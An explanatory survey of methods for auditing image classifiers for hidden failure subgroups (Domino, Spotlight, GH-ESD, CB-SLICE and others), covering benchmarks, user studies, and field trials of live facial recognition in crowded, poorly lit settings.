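Domino gives errors more weight by modelling them separately from the embedding. It works in three steps.

1. **Embed.** CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, turns every test image into an embedding. It can also embed a phrase in the same space, so that "a crowd at night" should lie near photographs of crowds at night.
2. **Group.** A mixture model divides the images into groups whose members have similar embeddings, similar correct labels and similar predictions.
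3. **Describe.** The method compares each group's average embedding with thousands of phrases and returns the closest one.

The mixture model treats each image as a member of one unknown group j. Within a group, the embedding z follows a bell-shaped distribution around a centre, and each correct label y and each prediction ŷ has a fixed probability. The fitting procedure looks for the groups that maximise

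Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × [P(yᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Raising it tends to produce groups with more errors but less similar images. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10 and advise users to lower it when the groups look incoherent and raise it when they contain too few errors.

The fitting alternates between two calculations. It first works out each image's probability of belonging to each group, then uses those probabilities to update the groups' centres, spreads and label frequencies. The result depends on the starting groups, so Domino fills each one mostly with a single type of outcome, such as people the classifier missed. It fits 25 groups and ranks them by how much the predicted labels differ from the correct ones:

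Σ over classes |share of predictions − share of correct labels|

Keeping labels and predictions separate helps Domino distinguish missed people from false alarms, which can have the same loss. But its ranking would give a score of zero to a group with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, because the shares of positive labels and positive predictions would match. The starting groups make such mixtures less likely.

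To describe a group, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. Otherwise, the best phrase for a group of missed pedestrians might just be "a person". When Stanford AI Lab used Domino to examine how well a standard ImageNet network recognised cars, the groups it found included racing cars and cars photographed from inside. A company building self-driving cars can probably ignore the interiors, but the racing cars would matter to a sports broadcaster.

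### A worked example with twelve images

Suppose a street camera's classifier detects whether anyone is present, and all twelve test images contain at least one person. To keep the arithmetic simple, the embedding has only two numbers, darkness and crowding, each from 0 to 10.

| Image | Darkness | Crowding | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | person |
| B | 2 | 1 | person |
| C | 3 | 3 | person |
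| D | 1 | 7 | person |
| E | 2 | 8 | nobody |
| F | 3 | 9 | person |
| G | 8 | 2 | person |
| H | 9 | 1 | person |
| I | 10 | 3 | person |
| J | 5 | 8 | nobody |
| K | 9 | 7 | nobody |
| L | 10 | 9 | nobody |

Crowding alone doesn't explain the four errors (E, J, K and L), because the classifier got D and F right and those scenes are crowded too. An auditor who looked only at the errors might miss this, since all four are crowded scenes.

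We now fit a mixture model with four groups, γ = 10 and, for simplicity, a fixed spread of 1 in each direction. In one stable solution, the groups are A–C, D–F, G–I and J–L. The last is the "night and crowded" group, although nobody supplied that label.

Image J, taken at dusk, shows how the errors affect the grouping. It lies halfway between the centres of D–F (2, 8) and J–L (8, 8), so the embedding favours neither group. But the classifier missed everyone in J–L and erred on only a third of D–F. Its wrong answer on J therefore favours J–L, the dark group, by 3 to 1, and γ raises this to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1.

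The classifier also got image E wrong, but E is a bright scene. Its embedding favours the bright group by e¹⁸, or about 66 million to 1. This outweighs the error, which favours the dark group by 59,000 to 1, so E stays with D and F. If γ were 20, the error would favour the dark group by 3.5 billion to 1. E would join that group, which would no longer consist of similar scenes. A real embedding has a hundred or more numbers, which together usually provide much stronger evidence than the two used here, so a γ of 10 has less influence.

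In the ranking, J–L scores 2, the highest possible value, because every correct label is "person" and every prediction is "nobody". D–F scores 2/3, and the other groups score zero.

To describe J–L, the method subtracts the average of all twelve images, (5.25, 5), from the group's average, (8, 8), leaving (2.75, 3). Suppose the phrase "at night" has the embedding (1, 0), "a crowd" has (0, 1) and "a crowd at night" has (0.7, 0.7). The method scores each phrase by multiplying its two coordinates by 2.75 and 3 respectively and adding the results. The scores are 2.75, 3 and about 4, so it returns the highest-scoring phrase, "a crowd at night".

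If the embedding ignored brightness, the darkness column would disappear. The model could still put the four errors in one group, because their predictions differ from those for D and F, but the best phrase for the group would be "a crowd", which is the wrong explanation for its 100% error rate.

The 100% also overstates the failure rate, since the algorithm put J in the group partly because the classifier got it wrong. The auditor therefore has to measure the rate on held-out data, using only the description to choose images.

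### What Domino needs and what it can miss

Domino needs correctly labelled test images and the classifier's predictions on them, but not access to its internals, so an auditor can use it on a system available only through a supplier's interface. CLIP is ready to use for ordinary photographs, but it is likely to produce poor embeddings of specialised images such as X-rays, and someone may have to train a replacement on images paired with text. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one on about 90,000 chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports.

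Such a model learns best about properties described in its training text. People seldom note in captions that a photograph is slightly underexposed or that two pedestrians overlap, so the embedding may contain little information about either. Domino also compresses long embeddings to 128 numbers, keeping the directions in which the images vary most. If only a few images are dark, this step could discard much of the information about brightness. A single embedding for a whole street scene may fail to capture a small crowd in one corner.

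An auditor can check for the first two problems before starting the search by testing whether a simple model can predict light level from the compressed embedding, using a few hundred images taken at known light levels. If the model can't, a search that finds no lighting problem is not evidence that none exists.

### Searching the classifier's own representation

Two earlier methods use the classifier's own embedding, taken from the last layer before its answer, and so require access to the network. GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues published in 2020, was designed to find hidden groups for use in retraining. It reduces the embeddings to a few dimensions and clusters the images of each class separately, so it can't find a group that spans several classes, such as all objects photographed at night. When d'Eon and colleagues ran it on their face classifier, it produced six clusters, and the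 three with the highest average loss each mixed different camera angles, lighting and obstructions. On ImageNet it failed because 50 images per class were too few to divide further.

Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, doesn't divide up the whole collection. It searches for one region with high average loss, giving each image a weight that falls with its distance from the region's centre μ:

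kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖zᵢ − μ‖², 0)

The method adjusts μ and τ, which controls the width, to maximise the weighted average loss, Σkᵢℓᵢ / Σkᵢ. It also sets a minimum size S for the sum of the weights, because otherwise the region could shrink to the single worst image. To find another region, it reduces the losses of images it has already covered and searches again. Each search took under a minute on one graphics processor.

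Spotlight found lighting problems in the face classifier. One region contained shadowed or obscured faces, and another consisted mostly of Black people's faces in poor light. Other regions contained young children and faces seen from the side. Nobody had labelled the lighting or the angle. But Spotlight doesn't produce descriptions, so a person has to look through the images and work out what they share.

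The minimum region size limits what the search can find. d'Eon and colleagues set it at 2% of the images for vision models, because smaller regions were too selective to show a pattern. If crowds on rainy nights make up 0.5% of the images, they can contribute at most a quarter of a region's weight, and other images will make up the rest.

The classifier's own embedding is most useful when the errors come from a spurious correlation. A network that relies on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung has to represent chest drains somewhere. The embedding can be less useful for errors caused by darkness. If the network can't detect a person in a black frame, it may represent the image much as it represents an empty street, and the error will lie among many correct answers.

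### Comparing hard images with easy ones

Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, describe a method that needs no correct labels. It separates images into hard and easy ones by the model's confidence, then clusters each set in the embedding space of an open version of CLIP. For each hard cluster it finds the nearest easy one, which should show similar content. It then looks for sentences that fit the hard cluster better than the easy one:

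score = similarity(sentence, hard cluster) − similarity(sentence, easy cluster)

They tried several versions of this comparison on a driving model that labels every pixel of a street scene. The model had learned from pictures taken in daylight and clear weather, and the researchers tested it on three collections with other conditions. They counted a sentence as correct if the model did worse than average by a set margin on the images the sentence described. Night was a real weakness on all three collections. On one collection, every version identified night, and between them the versions also correctly identified fog and rain.

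On a collection of bad-weather scenes, however, the versions that compare each hard cluster with the nearest easy clusters missed night, because the easy clusters also contained night images and the difference cancelled out. A simpler version, which only listed the sentences closest to each hard cluster, reported night. Most versions wrongly reported fog and rain because these conditions described the clusters well, but the model's accuracy in them was not low enough to count as a weakness. On a varied collection of Indian street scenes, fog and rain were real weaknesses, but no version found either. All three comparing versions also wrongly reported a "crowded foreground".

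The comparison can therefore miss darkness when some dark images are easy, as well-lit streets may be. Using confidence instead of correct labels saves money, but if a detector wrongly and confidently reports an empty street, the image will be classed as easy even though it is one of the detector's worst failures. Csurka and colleagues also tried splitting the bad-weather images by measured accuracy. The versions of the method that compare easy and hard images then found night but missed motion blur and underexposure, which they had found using confidence.

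The user also has to supply the sentences. If "taken at night" isn't on the list, the method can't return it, however clear the pattern is. A long list, though, produces near-duplicates. When a language model wrote the sentences, "enigmatic night" and "miraculous midnight" were both candidates for a limited number of places in the results.

### Adding reports and camera records

If the image embedding doesn't capture a condition, another record may contain it. Liu and colleagues extended Domino's mixture model to chest X-rays accompanied by radiologists' reports and scanner metadata. They turned the metadata into short texts, embedded all three sources with one medical image-and-text model and concatenated the embeddings. Each source gets equal weight because the auditor doesn't know in advance which one matters.

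They also replaced Domino's phrases with words from the records. The method compares each word's prominence in the records of the error group with its prominence in those of correctly classified images of the same class, giving less weight to words that appear everywhere. In one test, the researchers trained a network with very few side-view images of enlarged hearts, and "lateral" was the most distinctive word. In another, they corrupted the labels of frontal images, and the method returned "portable", which fits because portable machines usually take frontal X-rays.

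Metadata helped a great deal when it recorded the condition directly, as with the side views. Metadata alone was unreliable when the errors came from wrong labels, and more than half of those runs produced no usable group. In the twelve-image example, a log of the camera's exposure settings would restore the missing darkness column, but few cameras record crowding.

In an early trial, Liu and colleagues clustered only the misclassified images within each class, and the groups matched the planted failures much better. This was a single run, but removing the correctly classified images plausibly makes patterns among the errors easier to separate. The auditor still needs those images afterwards to find out whether a group's condition raises the error rate.

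### Conditions chosen in advance

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, avoid having to interpret clusters by listing the conditions before the search. Nobody has to label the images by hand, because CLIP judges whether each condition applies. A program called SliceLine then checks every condition and every pair of conditions. It scores a subgroup S of a dataset D by

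0.95 × [e(S) − e(D)] / e(D) − 0.05 × (|D| − |S|) / |S|

where e is the error rate and the bars mean the number of images. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small subgroup. A condition present in 1% of the images scores above zero only if its error rate is more than 6.2 times the average, so the search favours common conditions over rare ones.

CLIP's labels contain mistakes, which usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose CLIP labels some images "dark" and the rest "bright". Let a and b be the classifier's error rates in these two sets, and let p and q be the shares of "dark" and "bright" labels that are right. The corrected error rate for images that really are dark is

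[a × q − b × (1 − p)] / (p + q − 1)

If the classifier errs on 30% of the images labelled dark and 10% of those labelled bright, and 70% of the dark labels and 90% of the bright labels are correct, the corrected error rate for images that really are dark is (0.27 − 0.03)/0.6, or 40%. The corrected rate for images that really are bright is 6.7%. The correction widens the gap from 20 points to 33.

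People have to check a sample of CLIP's labels to estimate p and q, and Gannamaneni and colleagues used 60 images for each label. This takes little work but leaves considerable uncertainty. A p of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the corrected error rate in the example could be from 35% to 48%. The uncertainty grows as p + q approaches 1, where the labels carry no information. On one driving collection, CLIP's "blurry" labels were right 71% of the time and its "not blurry" labels 48%. The denominator, p + q − 1, was therefore only 0.19, which magnifies sampling errors about fivefold. The method discards conditions for which the denominator is close to zero.

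The formula also assumes that the classifier errs equally often on dark images that CLIP labels correctly and on dark images that it mislabels. This may well be false, since the darkest images are hard for both the classifier and CLIP. Suppose CLIP labels half the images dark, and the classifier fails on every dark image that CLIP labels bright, with everything else as before. The true error rate on dark images is then 47.5%, but the formula gives 37%. Gannamaneni and colleagues found in their experiments that the assumption doesn't always hold, and had found in earlier work that CLIP labels pedestrians less well in low light and when something hides them.

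The method can't find a condition that isn't on its list, which for driving images covered age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour, blur, size and, where available, occlusion, but neither lighting nor crowding. In two driving collections, one with many night scenes and one with rather grey scenes, the weak subgroups repeatedly involved occlusion, skin colour and dark or bright clothing. Poor light could explain some of these results. The researchers also removed small pedestrians, because CLIP couldn't label them reliably and their size would have dominated the results. This makes sense when looking for other weaknesses, but it removes many of the people in crowds.

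### Testing hypotheses written in language

A list of separate conditions can't easily express how objects relate to each other. The labels "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't show whether a person or a parked car is in the way, which matters to an auditor who wants to separate crowding from other occlusion. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) test whole sentences instead, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". They first released the method as SliceLens in December 2025.

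The hypotheses come from two sources. First, a language model reads a short description of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night". Second, a vision-language model describes parts of the test images, and the language model turns recurring features of those descriptions into further hypotheses. These can cover peculiarities of the collection that general knowledge would not suggest.

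The method then shows the vision-language model each relevant region of an image, marked with a box, and asks whether the hypothesis applies. The regions include objects the detector found, objects it missed and false alarms. The method doesn't just record yes or no, but computes a score from the strength z that the model assigns to each answer:

score = e^z(yes) / [e^z(yes) + e^z(no)]

If darkness causes misses, the detector should fail more often as the score for "at night" rises. The method keeps regions with a score above 0.5, sorts them and moves a window along the list. Within each window it fits a straight line of error against score, and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. In one test it rejected "very distant cars" because errors didn't rise consistently with the score. There were too few cars largely hidden by trees to reach a conclusion about them.

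This test can flag chance results and miss real failures. A window can hold as few as about five regions, and the test picks the steepest of many slopes, which makes chance results more likely. In a window of five regions with evenly spaced scores from 0.90 to 0.94, a single error at the highest score gives a slope of 20, a hundred times the threshold. Larger windows reduce the problem, and Zhang and colleagues also offer a version based on rank correlation with a significance test. The test can miss a real failure if the vision-language model gives every night image a score near 1. A detector that misses 40% of people throughout the night may then show no reliable slope, so an auditor should also compare the error rates with and without the condition.

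The method needs labelled boxes, the detector's output, a language model and a vision-language model, but not access to the detector's internals. Scoring 1,000 images took about ten seconds with a small open model on one data-centre graphics processor, compared with five minutes using a commercial model. An embedding model took a tenth of a second but matched hypotheses to images less accurately. In poor light, the vision-language model may not recognise that one person is standing behind another. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a collection with few examples of a failure may not reveal it, and that the generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

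### Errors traced to mistaken concepts

All these methods draw their descriptions from outside the classifier, so a description names something the failed images share, which may not be what misled the network. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named properties of an image, called concepts, and then uses only those to choose its answer. For a street scene, the concepts might be "dark", "partly hidden" and "upright figure", and the answer "person" or "nobody".

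The method uses only misclassified images. It first selects the concepts that most influence the wrong answers, by setting each concept to absent and then to present and measuring how the answer changes:

influence of concept i = (1 − cᵢ) × D(answer if absent, answer) + cᵢ × D(answer if present, answer)

Here cᵢ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The method then clusters the images by their predictions for these concepts, adjusting the clusters so that members tend to share both true and predicted concept values. This groups images with the same mistake. The method describes each group by the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to it.

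In a test with birds, one group contained land birds that the network had misclassified as water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. Most land birds photographed against water were classified correctly, so the background alone didn't explain these errors.

In some groups, the network predicts every concept correctly but still gives the wrong answer. In a task that required adding two digits, it correctly identified both digits as 1 but got the sum wrong when they weren't red, because 90% of such pairs in the data were red. An auditor could use the same distinction between wrong concepts and wrong answers to diagnose errors on crowds at night. If the network fails to predict "upright figure", it can't recognise people in those scenes. If it predicts every concept correctly and still answers "nobody", it was probably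 trained on too few examples of that combination of concepts.

This method has the strictest requirements of those described here. Someone must label or generate the concepts, and the classifier must be a concept bottleneck model, which most deployed systems are not. Developers can build one on top of an existing network, but the audit then covers the errors of the new model, which may differ from those of the deployed one. If the concepts include neither lighting nor crowding, the method will attribute errors to whatever concepts it has. It also examines only misclassified images, so a group described as "dark" and "partly hidden" shows how some errors arise but not how often the classifier fails in such scenes.

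## Tests of whether subgroup search finds real problems

A subgroup search almost always returns something, and the groups it returns can look plausible even if the classifier doesn't fail on them. Researchers usually test a search method by giving a classifier a weakness on purpose. For example, they train it on very few night images, confirm that it does badly at night, and run the search without the night labels. The method passes if one of the groups it returns consists of night images.

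### Scoring a planted weakness

Most search methods rank the images in each group by how well they fit it. The usual score is the precision among the top k images, with k normally set to 10:

precision at k = (number of the group's top k images that belong to the planted subgroup) / k

If eight of the top ten images show night scenes, the score is 0.8. When a program returns several groups, the tester uses the one that best matches the planted subgroup.

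The score is generous because it counts only the best group a program returns, and an auditor has no labels with which to pick that group. A program that returns many groups can also score well by chance. If the planted subgroup makes up 10% of the images and a program returns 25 groups chosen at random, the best of them will score about 0.3 on average. The score also ignores every image ranked below the tenth in a group.

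In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Domino along with a test of this kind, which had 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some settings, the subgroup made up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data. In others, the label was correlated with an irrelevant feature, or up to 30% of the subgroup's training labels were wrong. Domino identified the planted subgroup in 36% of the settings, and no earlier method exceeded 23%.

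A trained classifier can also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and the test does not count finding one of these as a success. To avoid this problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted weaknesses were random.

### Results for newer methods

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE, their concept-based method, with older ones on four datasets. In the first, most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, so the planted subgroups are land birds on water and water birds on land. The second contains celebrity portraits, and its weak subgroups are blond men and heavily made-up women. The third shows cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. In the fourth, the network adds two handwritten digits. The table gives precision among the top ten for one type of concept bottleneck network. HiBug2 searches combinations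 of named attributes, and k-means is ordinary clustering that does not use information about errors.

| Method | Birds | Portraits | Cats and dogs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| k-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

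CB-SLICE had an easier search than most competing methods because it examines only misclassified images. The published error rates imply that about 44% of the misclassified birds belonged to a planted subgroup, compared with 5% of all birds. Its list of concepts also included the backgrounds that defined the weakness. An auditor looking for errors in dark images would get the same help only by putting "dark" on the list before the search.

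Below the top ten images, the groups can be much less pure. Planted birds made up 72% of the top ten images in Domino's best-matching groups, but only 17% of the whole groups. For CB-SLICE, the whole-group figure was 70%.

Domino's score on the birds also depends heavily on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GH-ESD, list a published score of 1.00 for Domino. This probably differs from Konforti and colleagues' score partly because the dataset's official validation and test images contain the subgroups in balanced numbers, whereas Konforti and colleagues kept the rare subgroups as rare as in training. Only 44 of their 3,696 search images showed water birds on land. Street-camera footage is more like their version, because a rare condition is also rare in the images an auditor searches.

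GH-ESD also scored 1.00 on the birds. The two methods differed much more on a collection of animals, plants and transport routes in six contexts, including dim lighting. GH-ESD scored 0.64 to 0.69 there, depending on how strongly the categories were tied to the contexts, and Domino scored 0.24 to 0.27.

### A benchmark of real failures

Tests that use planted weaknesses may make subgroup search look easier than it is. Researchers can plant a weakness only where they have labels for the condition, and labelled conditions are usually easy to name and recognise in a picture. Real failures can be gradual and involve several conditions at once, as when people in a crowd are also distant and badly lit.

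Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from errors that occurred naturally rather than errors planted for the test. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on about 12,000 street scenes, everyday photographs and pictures of faces. Three experienced researchers studied the errors and defined 21 kinds of failure for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours assigning objects to these kinds.

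GH-ESD scored 0.73 on the detection failures, against 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for an older clustering method adapted to detectors. GH-ESD did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false alarms (0.64). HiBug2 scored lower than GH-ESD even though it proposed 3,666 subgroups to GH-ESD's 102, which gave it far more chances of matching by luck.

Most of GH-ESD's success came from general knowledge about vision. It scored 0.62 using only the hypotheses that a language model wrote from a description of the task, and 0.21 using only those drawn from the images. The method may therefore be better at checking for problems people already suspect than at finding unexpected ones.

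The benchmark is still easier than an audit. Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for objects that belonged to none of the defined failures, which removed the miscellaneous errors an auditor would have to sort through in real footage. None of the 21 detection failures concerns darkness or crowds of people, although several involve blur or partly hidden objects.

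A high-scoring description can also be wrong. In one real failure, detectors missed people sitting in cars. The best-matching hypothesis was "out of focus person", which scored 0.9 because nine of its top ten images showed people in cars. A developer who read only the description might try to fix the problem with a sharper lens. In a separate check, Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the descriptions matched the real failures, but the judge was the same language model that had helped to write the descriptions.

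They also tested whether a discovered subgroup helped improve a detector. Average precision for bicycles was 27.2 before retraining, 28.6 after ordinary retraining and 33.6 after retraining that emphasised bicycles partly hidden by people. However, the retraining with this emphasis also used a learning rate five times as high, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing the subgroup.

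### Several weaknesses at once

Deployed classifiers probably have more than one weakness. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested how having several weaknesses affects the search for them. They generated pictures of coloured shapes and trained networks to detect whether a square was present, deliberately mislabelling the training images in one to three subgroups. The networks were almost always wrong in those subgroups and about 99% accurate elsewhere, so the researchers knew every weakness.

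The researchers counted a weakness as found if a method returned groups of images that together contained at least 80% of the images with that weakness, and at least 80% of the images in each group had it. The methods tested included the researchers' own, PlaneSpot, which compresses the classifier's embedding to two dimensions and clusters the images by position and by the classifier's confidence, and Barlow, which uses a decision tree. They repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

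| Method | Weaknesses found, shapes | Wrong groups, shapes | Weaknesses found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The share of wrong groups leaves out runs in which a method found nothing, so it is probably too favourable.

All four methods found a smaller share of the weaknesses, and returned more wrong groups, when a network had two or three weaknesses instead of one. Many of these errors came from merging separate weaknesses. If a street camera's classifier fails in rain and also fails on crowds, a search may put both kinds of image in one group that no single description fits. Narrow weaknesses were also harder to find than broad ones for every method on the photographs, and for every method except Spotlight on the shapes. A classifier that fails only on crowds on rainy nights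 would have a narrow weakness.

Tuning the search doesn't easily solve this. Two settings of Spotlight performed almost equally well on average but differed in how well they found broad and narrow weaknesses. Plumb and colleagues could see this difference because they already knew the models' weaknesses, which an auditor does not.

Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that it is not known whether weaknesses planted with wrong labels behave like natural ones. Planting also failed in some of the photographic tests, where only 65 of 90 networks learned every intended weakness.

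### A study with people

A group of images is useful only if someone can work out what it shows. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students with machine learning experience. The network it used was trained on COCO photographs and had no planted weaknesses.

Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images without knowing how each group was chosen. Four groups came from Domino, four came from PlaneSpot and four contained randomly chosen errors. For each group, the student wrote a description of the kind of image the network did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected up to 40 images that fitted the description. They counted the description as correct if the network recognised the object in these images at least 20 percentage points less often than in 100 typical images of the same object.

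Of the descriptions the four researchers could check, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The researchers had also designed PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

The study is small, with only 20 groups per method, and its observations are not independent, because three students described each group. The margin of error for Domino's 73% is about 13 points if every description counts separately, but about 19 if the three students were always right or wrong together. In that case, Domino's lead of 38 points over random errors would have a margin of about 29, so the advantage is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The study also covered only five kinds of object, and specialists who know their images well might interpret the groups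 differently.

The number of images that fitted a student's description was a poor guide to whether the description was correct. Students judged that about 13 of the 20 images fitted their description for both algorithms, compared with 9 for random errors. But descriptions that fitted at least 15 images were correct only 60% of the time, about the same as the rest. A search for errors can pick out an unrepresentative part of a subgroup. If a detector finds 90% of people at night, the search may return only images of the 10% it misses, making it look as if the detector never works at night.

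The students also often described the same group differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups the algorithms produced, and all three disagreed on 30%.

To check each description, the researchers found matching images by ranking them with CLIP, which favours clear, typical views. The network recognised 88% of the broccoli in the 100 images that CLIP ranked highest, but 58% of all broccoli. To offset this bias, the researchers chose the comparison images with CLIP too. They could not find 15 matching images for 44 of the 180 descriptions, so the results provide little evidence about rare conditions. They also appear to have drawn the images from the pool that the algorithms had searched, in which case some images could have been used both to generate a description and to confirm it.

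Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let users test a description immediately and that look for images contradicting it. GH-ESD partly does this by comparing each hypothesis with both correct detections and errors before reporting it. On the benchmark of real failures, its test scored an average of 3.7% higher on a combined measure of precision and recall than a simple limit on the error rate. CB-SLICE instead ranks its groups by how similar their images are and how consistently the network gets them wrong. The user study is a reason for caution about this ranking, because a network can make a coherent group of errors without doing badly on all similar images.

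### Asking users what went wrong

A classifier's users may notice patterns in its errors that its developers would not. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) trained a network that detected eyeglasses in portraits with over 99% accuracy. They showed online workers images it had misclassified, and the workers wrote 163 reports on why they thought it had failed.

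Ten machine learning practitioners then explored the reports with a program that displayed related phrases close together. Seven suspected thin, clear or missing rims, five suspected dark lenses and four suspected covered eyes. Only one suggested shadows over the eyes.

To test the most common of these suspicions, Cabrera and colleagues retrained the network with 673 extra images that represented them. This network did better than one retrained with 644 ordinary extra images at almost every training set size, although the benefit shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that at least some of the suspicions were right, but the experiment tested them together, so it can't show which.

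Workers' reports, like clusters of errors, describe only failures, so they can't show that a condition makes errors more likely. A worker might also blame the clear frames of a pair of glasses when the real problem is that the glasses are worn low on the nose.

The researchers also selected the errors in advance, so the workers didn't have to notice them. People using or affected by a deployed system can report only the errors they notice. Travellers at a passport kiosk know whether they are wearing glasses, so they can tell when the machine is wrong. Pedestrians whom a street camera fails to detect receive no message and will probably never know. Someone stopped because of a false alarm finds out, so reports about such a camera would probably describe false alarms much more often than misses.

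### AI agents that run their own tests

Recent agents can form a hypothesis and design an experiment to test it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that uses a language model to look for features that a vision model relies on. SAIA generates images or edits existing ones, observes how the model's scores change and proposes an explanation. It then creates new images with and without the suspected feature. If the scores don't differ as expected, it revises the explanation and tries again, usually stopping after two to four rounds.

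The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted dependencies, and repeated checking improved its explanations. In these models, a program reduced the detector's score whenever the chosen feature was absent, which is probably a cleaner pattern than most natural ones. But SAIA also found that a detector trained for driving relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. That reliance would put people crossing elsewhere at greater risk, although an auditor should confirm it on real footage because SAIA's final check uses generated images.

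Generating hypotheses may no longer be the hardest step. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) tested an agent on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. The agent looked for patterns in the data, not for classifier errors. It recovered one pattern that was visible only in the images, and the main obstacle was testing visual features statistically.

Both agents worked alone, so these tests don't show whether a human auditor does better with an AI assistant. Zhang and colleagues built an interactive version of GH-ESD in which people choose which hypotheses to test, but their published scores are for the automatic version.

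### What an unconfirmed subgroup is worth

If a search returned ten descriptions as reliable as those in the user study, roughly three to five would not mark a gap of 20 points. The number could be higher for street cameras, where the images are less clear and the conditions rarer. A developer who acted on all ten would waste effort on several, and retraining for one condition can make errors in others worse.

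A search that reports no problem is also weak evidence that none exists. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a classifier has a certain weakness, and the search would find it 48% of the time if it existed, as PlaneSpot did in photographs. If the search doesn't report the weakness, the probability falls only to 34%.

Confirming a finding takes relatively little data. Under the assumptions used earlier for sample sizes, with a 10% error rate on other images, about 71 new images per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap, even after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. The auditor should choose these images by the description alone and include difficult examples as well as the clear ones that an image search tends to rank first.

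## Field trials of face recognition in public places

New images can confirm that a classifier fails in a given condition, but field trials also test the rest of a working system, such as the position of the camera and whether the computer can keep up with a busy street. British police forces have commissioned several trials of live facial recognition, which they use to look for people whose photographs are on a watchlist. The software detects each face in the video, converts it into an embedding and compares this with the embeddings of the watchlist photographs. If the best similarity score reaches the operating threshold, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to approach the person.

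### How a seeded trial counts misses

A seeded field trial can measure misses, which leave no alert, because the testers know who walked past and when:

1. The testers photograph volunteers and add the photographs to the watchlist.
2. The volunteers walk past the cameras among the public while someone logs every pass.
3. The testers compare the log with the alerts. Any pass without an alert naming the right person counts as a miss.

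The results give two rates:

true positive identification rate (TPIR) = passes with a correct alert / all passes by people on the watchlist

false positive identification rate (FPIR) = passes with an alert / all passes by people not on the watchlist

The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is recall, calculated over passes instead of objects. To measure the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the testers can take the volunteers' photographs off the watchlist and run the same video again, so that any alert for a volunteer is false. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. A longer watchlist mainly raises FPIR, because each extra photograph is another one that a stranger might resemble. As long as false alerts are rare, a watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many of them.

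The system may miss a volunteer because someone blocked the camera's view of their face, because the software failed to detect the face, or because the correct photograph scored just below the threshold. The true-positive identification rate (TPIR) counts all of these as misses, so a trial has to record more than the alerts to explain them.

### Crowds and fading light in Cardiff

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017. The supplier, NEC, advertised its system as proven in the real world and able to cope with crowds and poor lighting. Davies, Innes and Dawson checked these claims in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (2018) by watching the system at large events in Cardiff, including a Champions League football final, a boxing match and rugby internationals.

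In dense crowds the video stuttered, alerts arrived late and the software sometimes froze or crashed. The delay was usually a second or two, but one alert took 90 seconds, by which time the person could have been well out of sight. After a rugby match against Scotland, the crowd was so dense for 15 to 20 minutes that the software stopped detecting faces, although it was still running. The cause was probably the computer rather than the images, because the software couldn't spread its work across the laptop's four processors and one of them had reached full load.

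The police responded by lowering the maximum number of faces the software analysed per second from 300 (10 in each of 30 frames) to 50 (5 in each of 10 frames). NEC eventually recommended 20.

With such a limit, crowding can cause misses even when every face is clearly visible. Suppose 20 people are in view together for four seconds and the software divides its attempts evenly among them. A limit of 50 faces per second allows 10 attempts per person, and a limit of 20 allows 4. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of producing a match, the system would find a wanted person 89% of the time at the higher limit (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and 59% at the lower one (1 − 0.8⁴). Attempts on the same face are not independent, so the true difference would probably be smaller.

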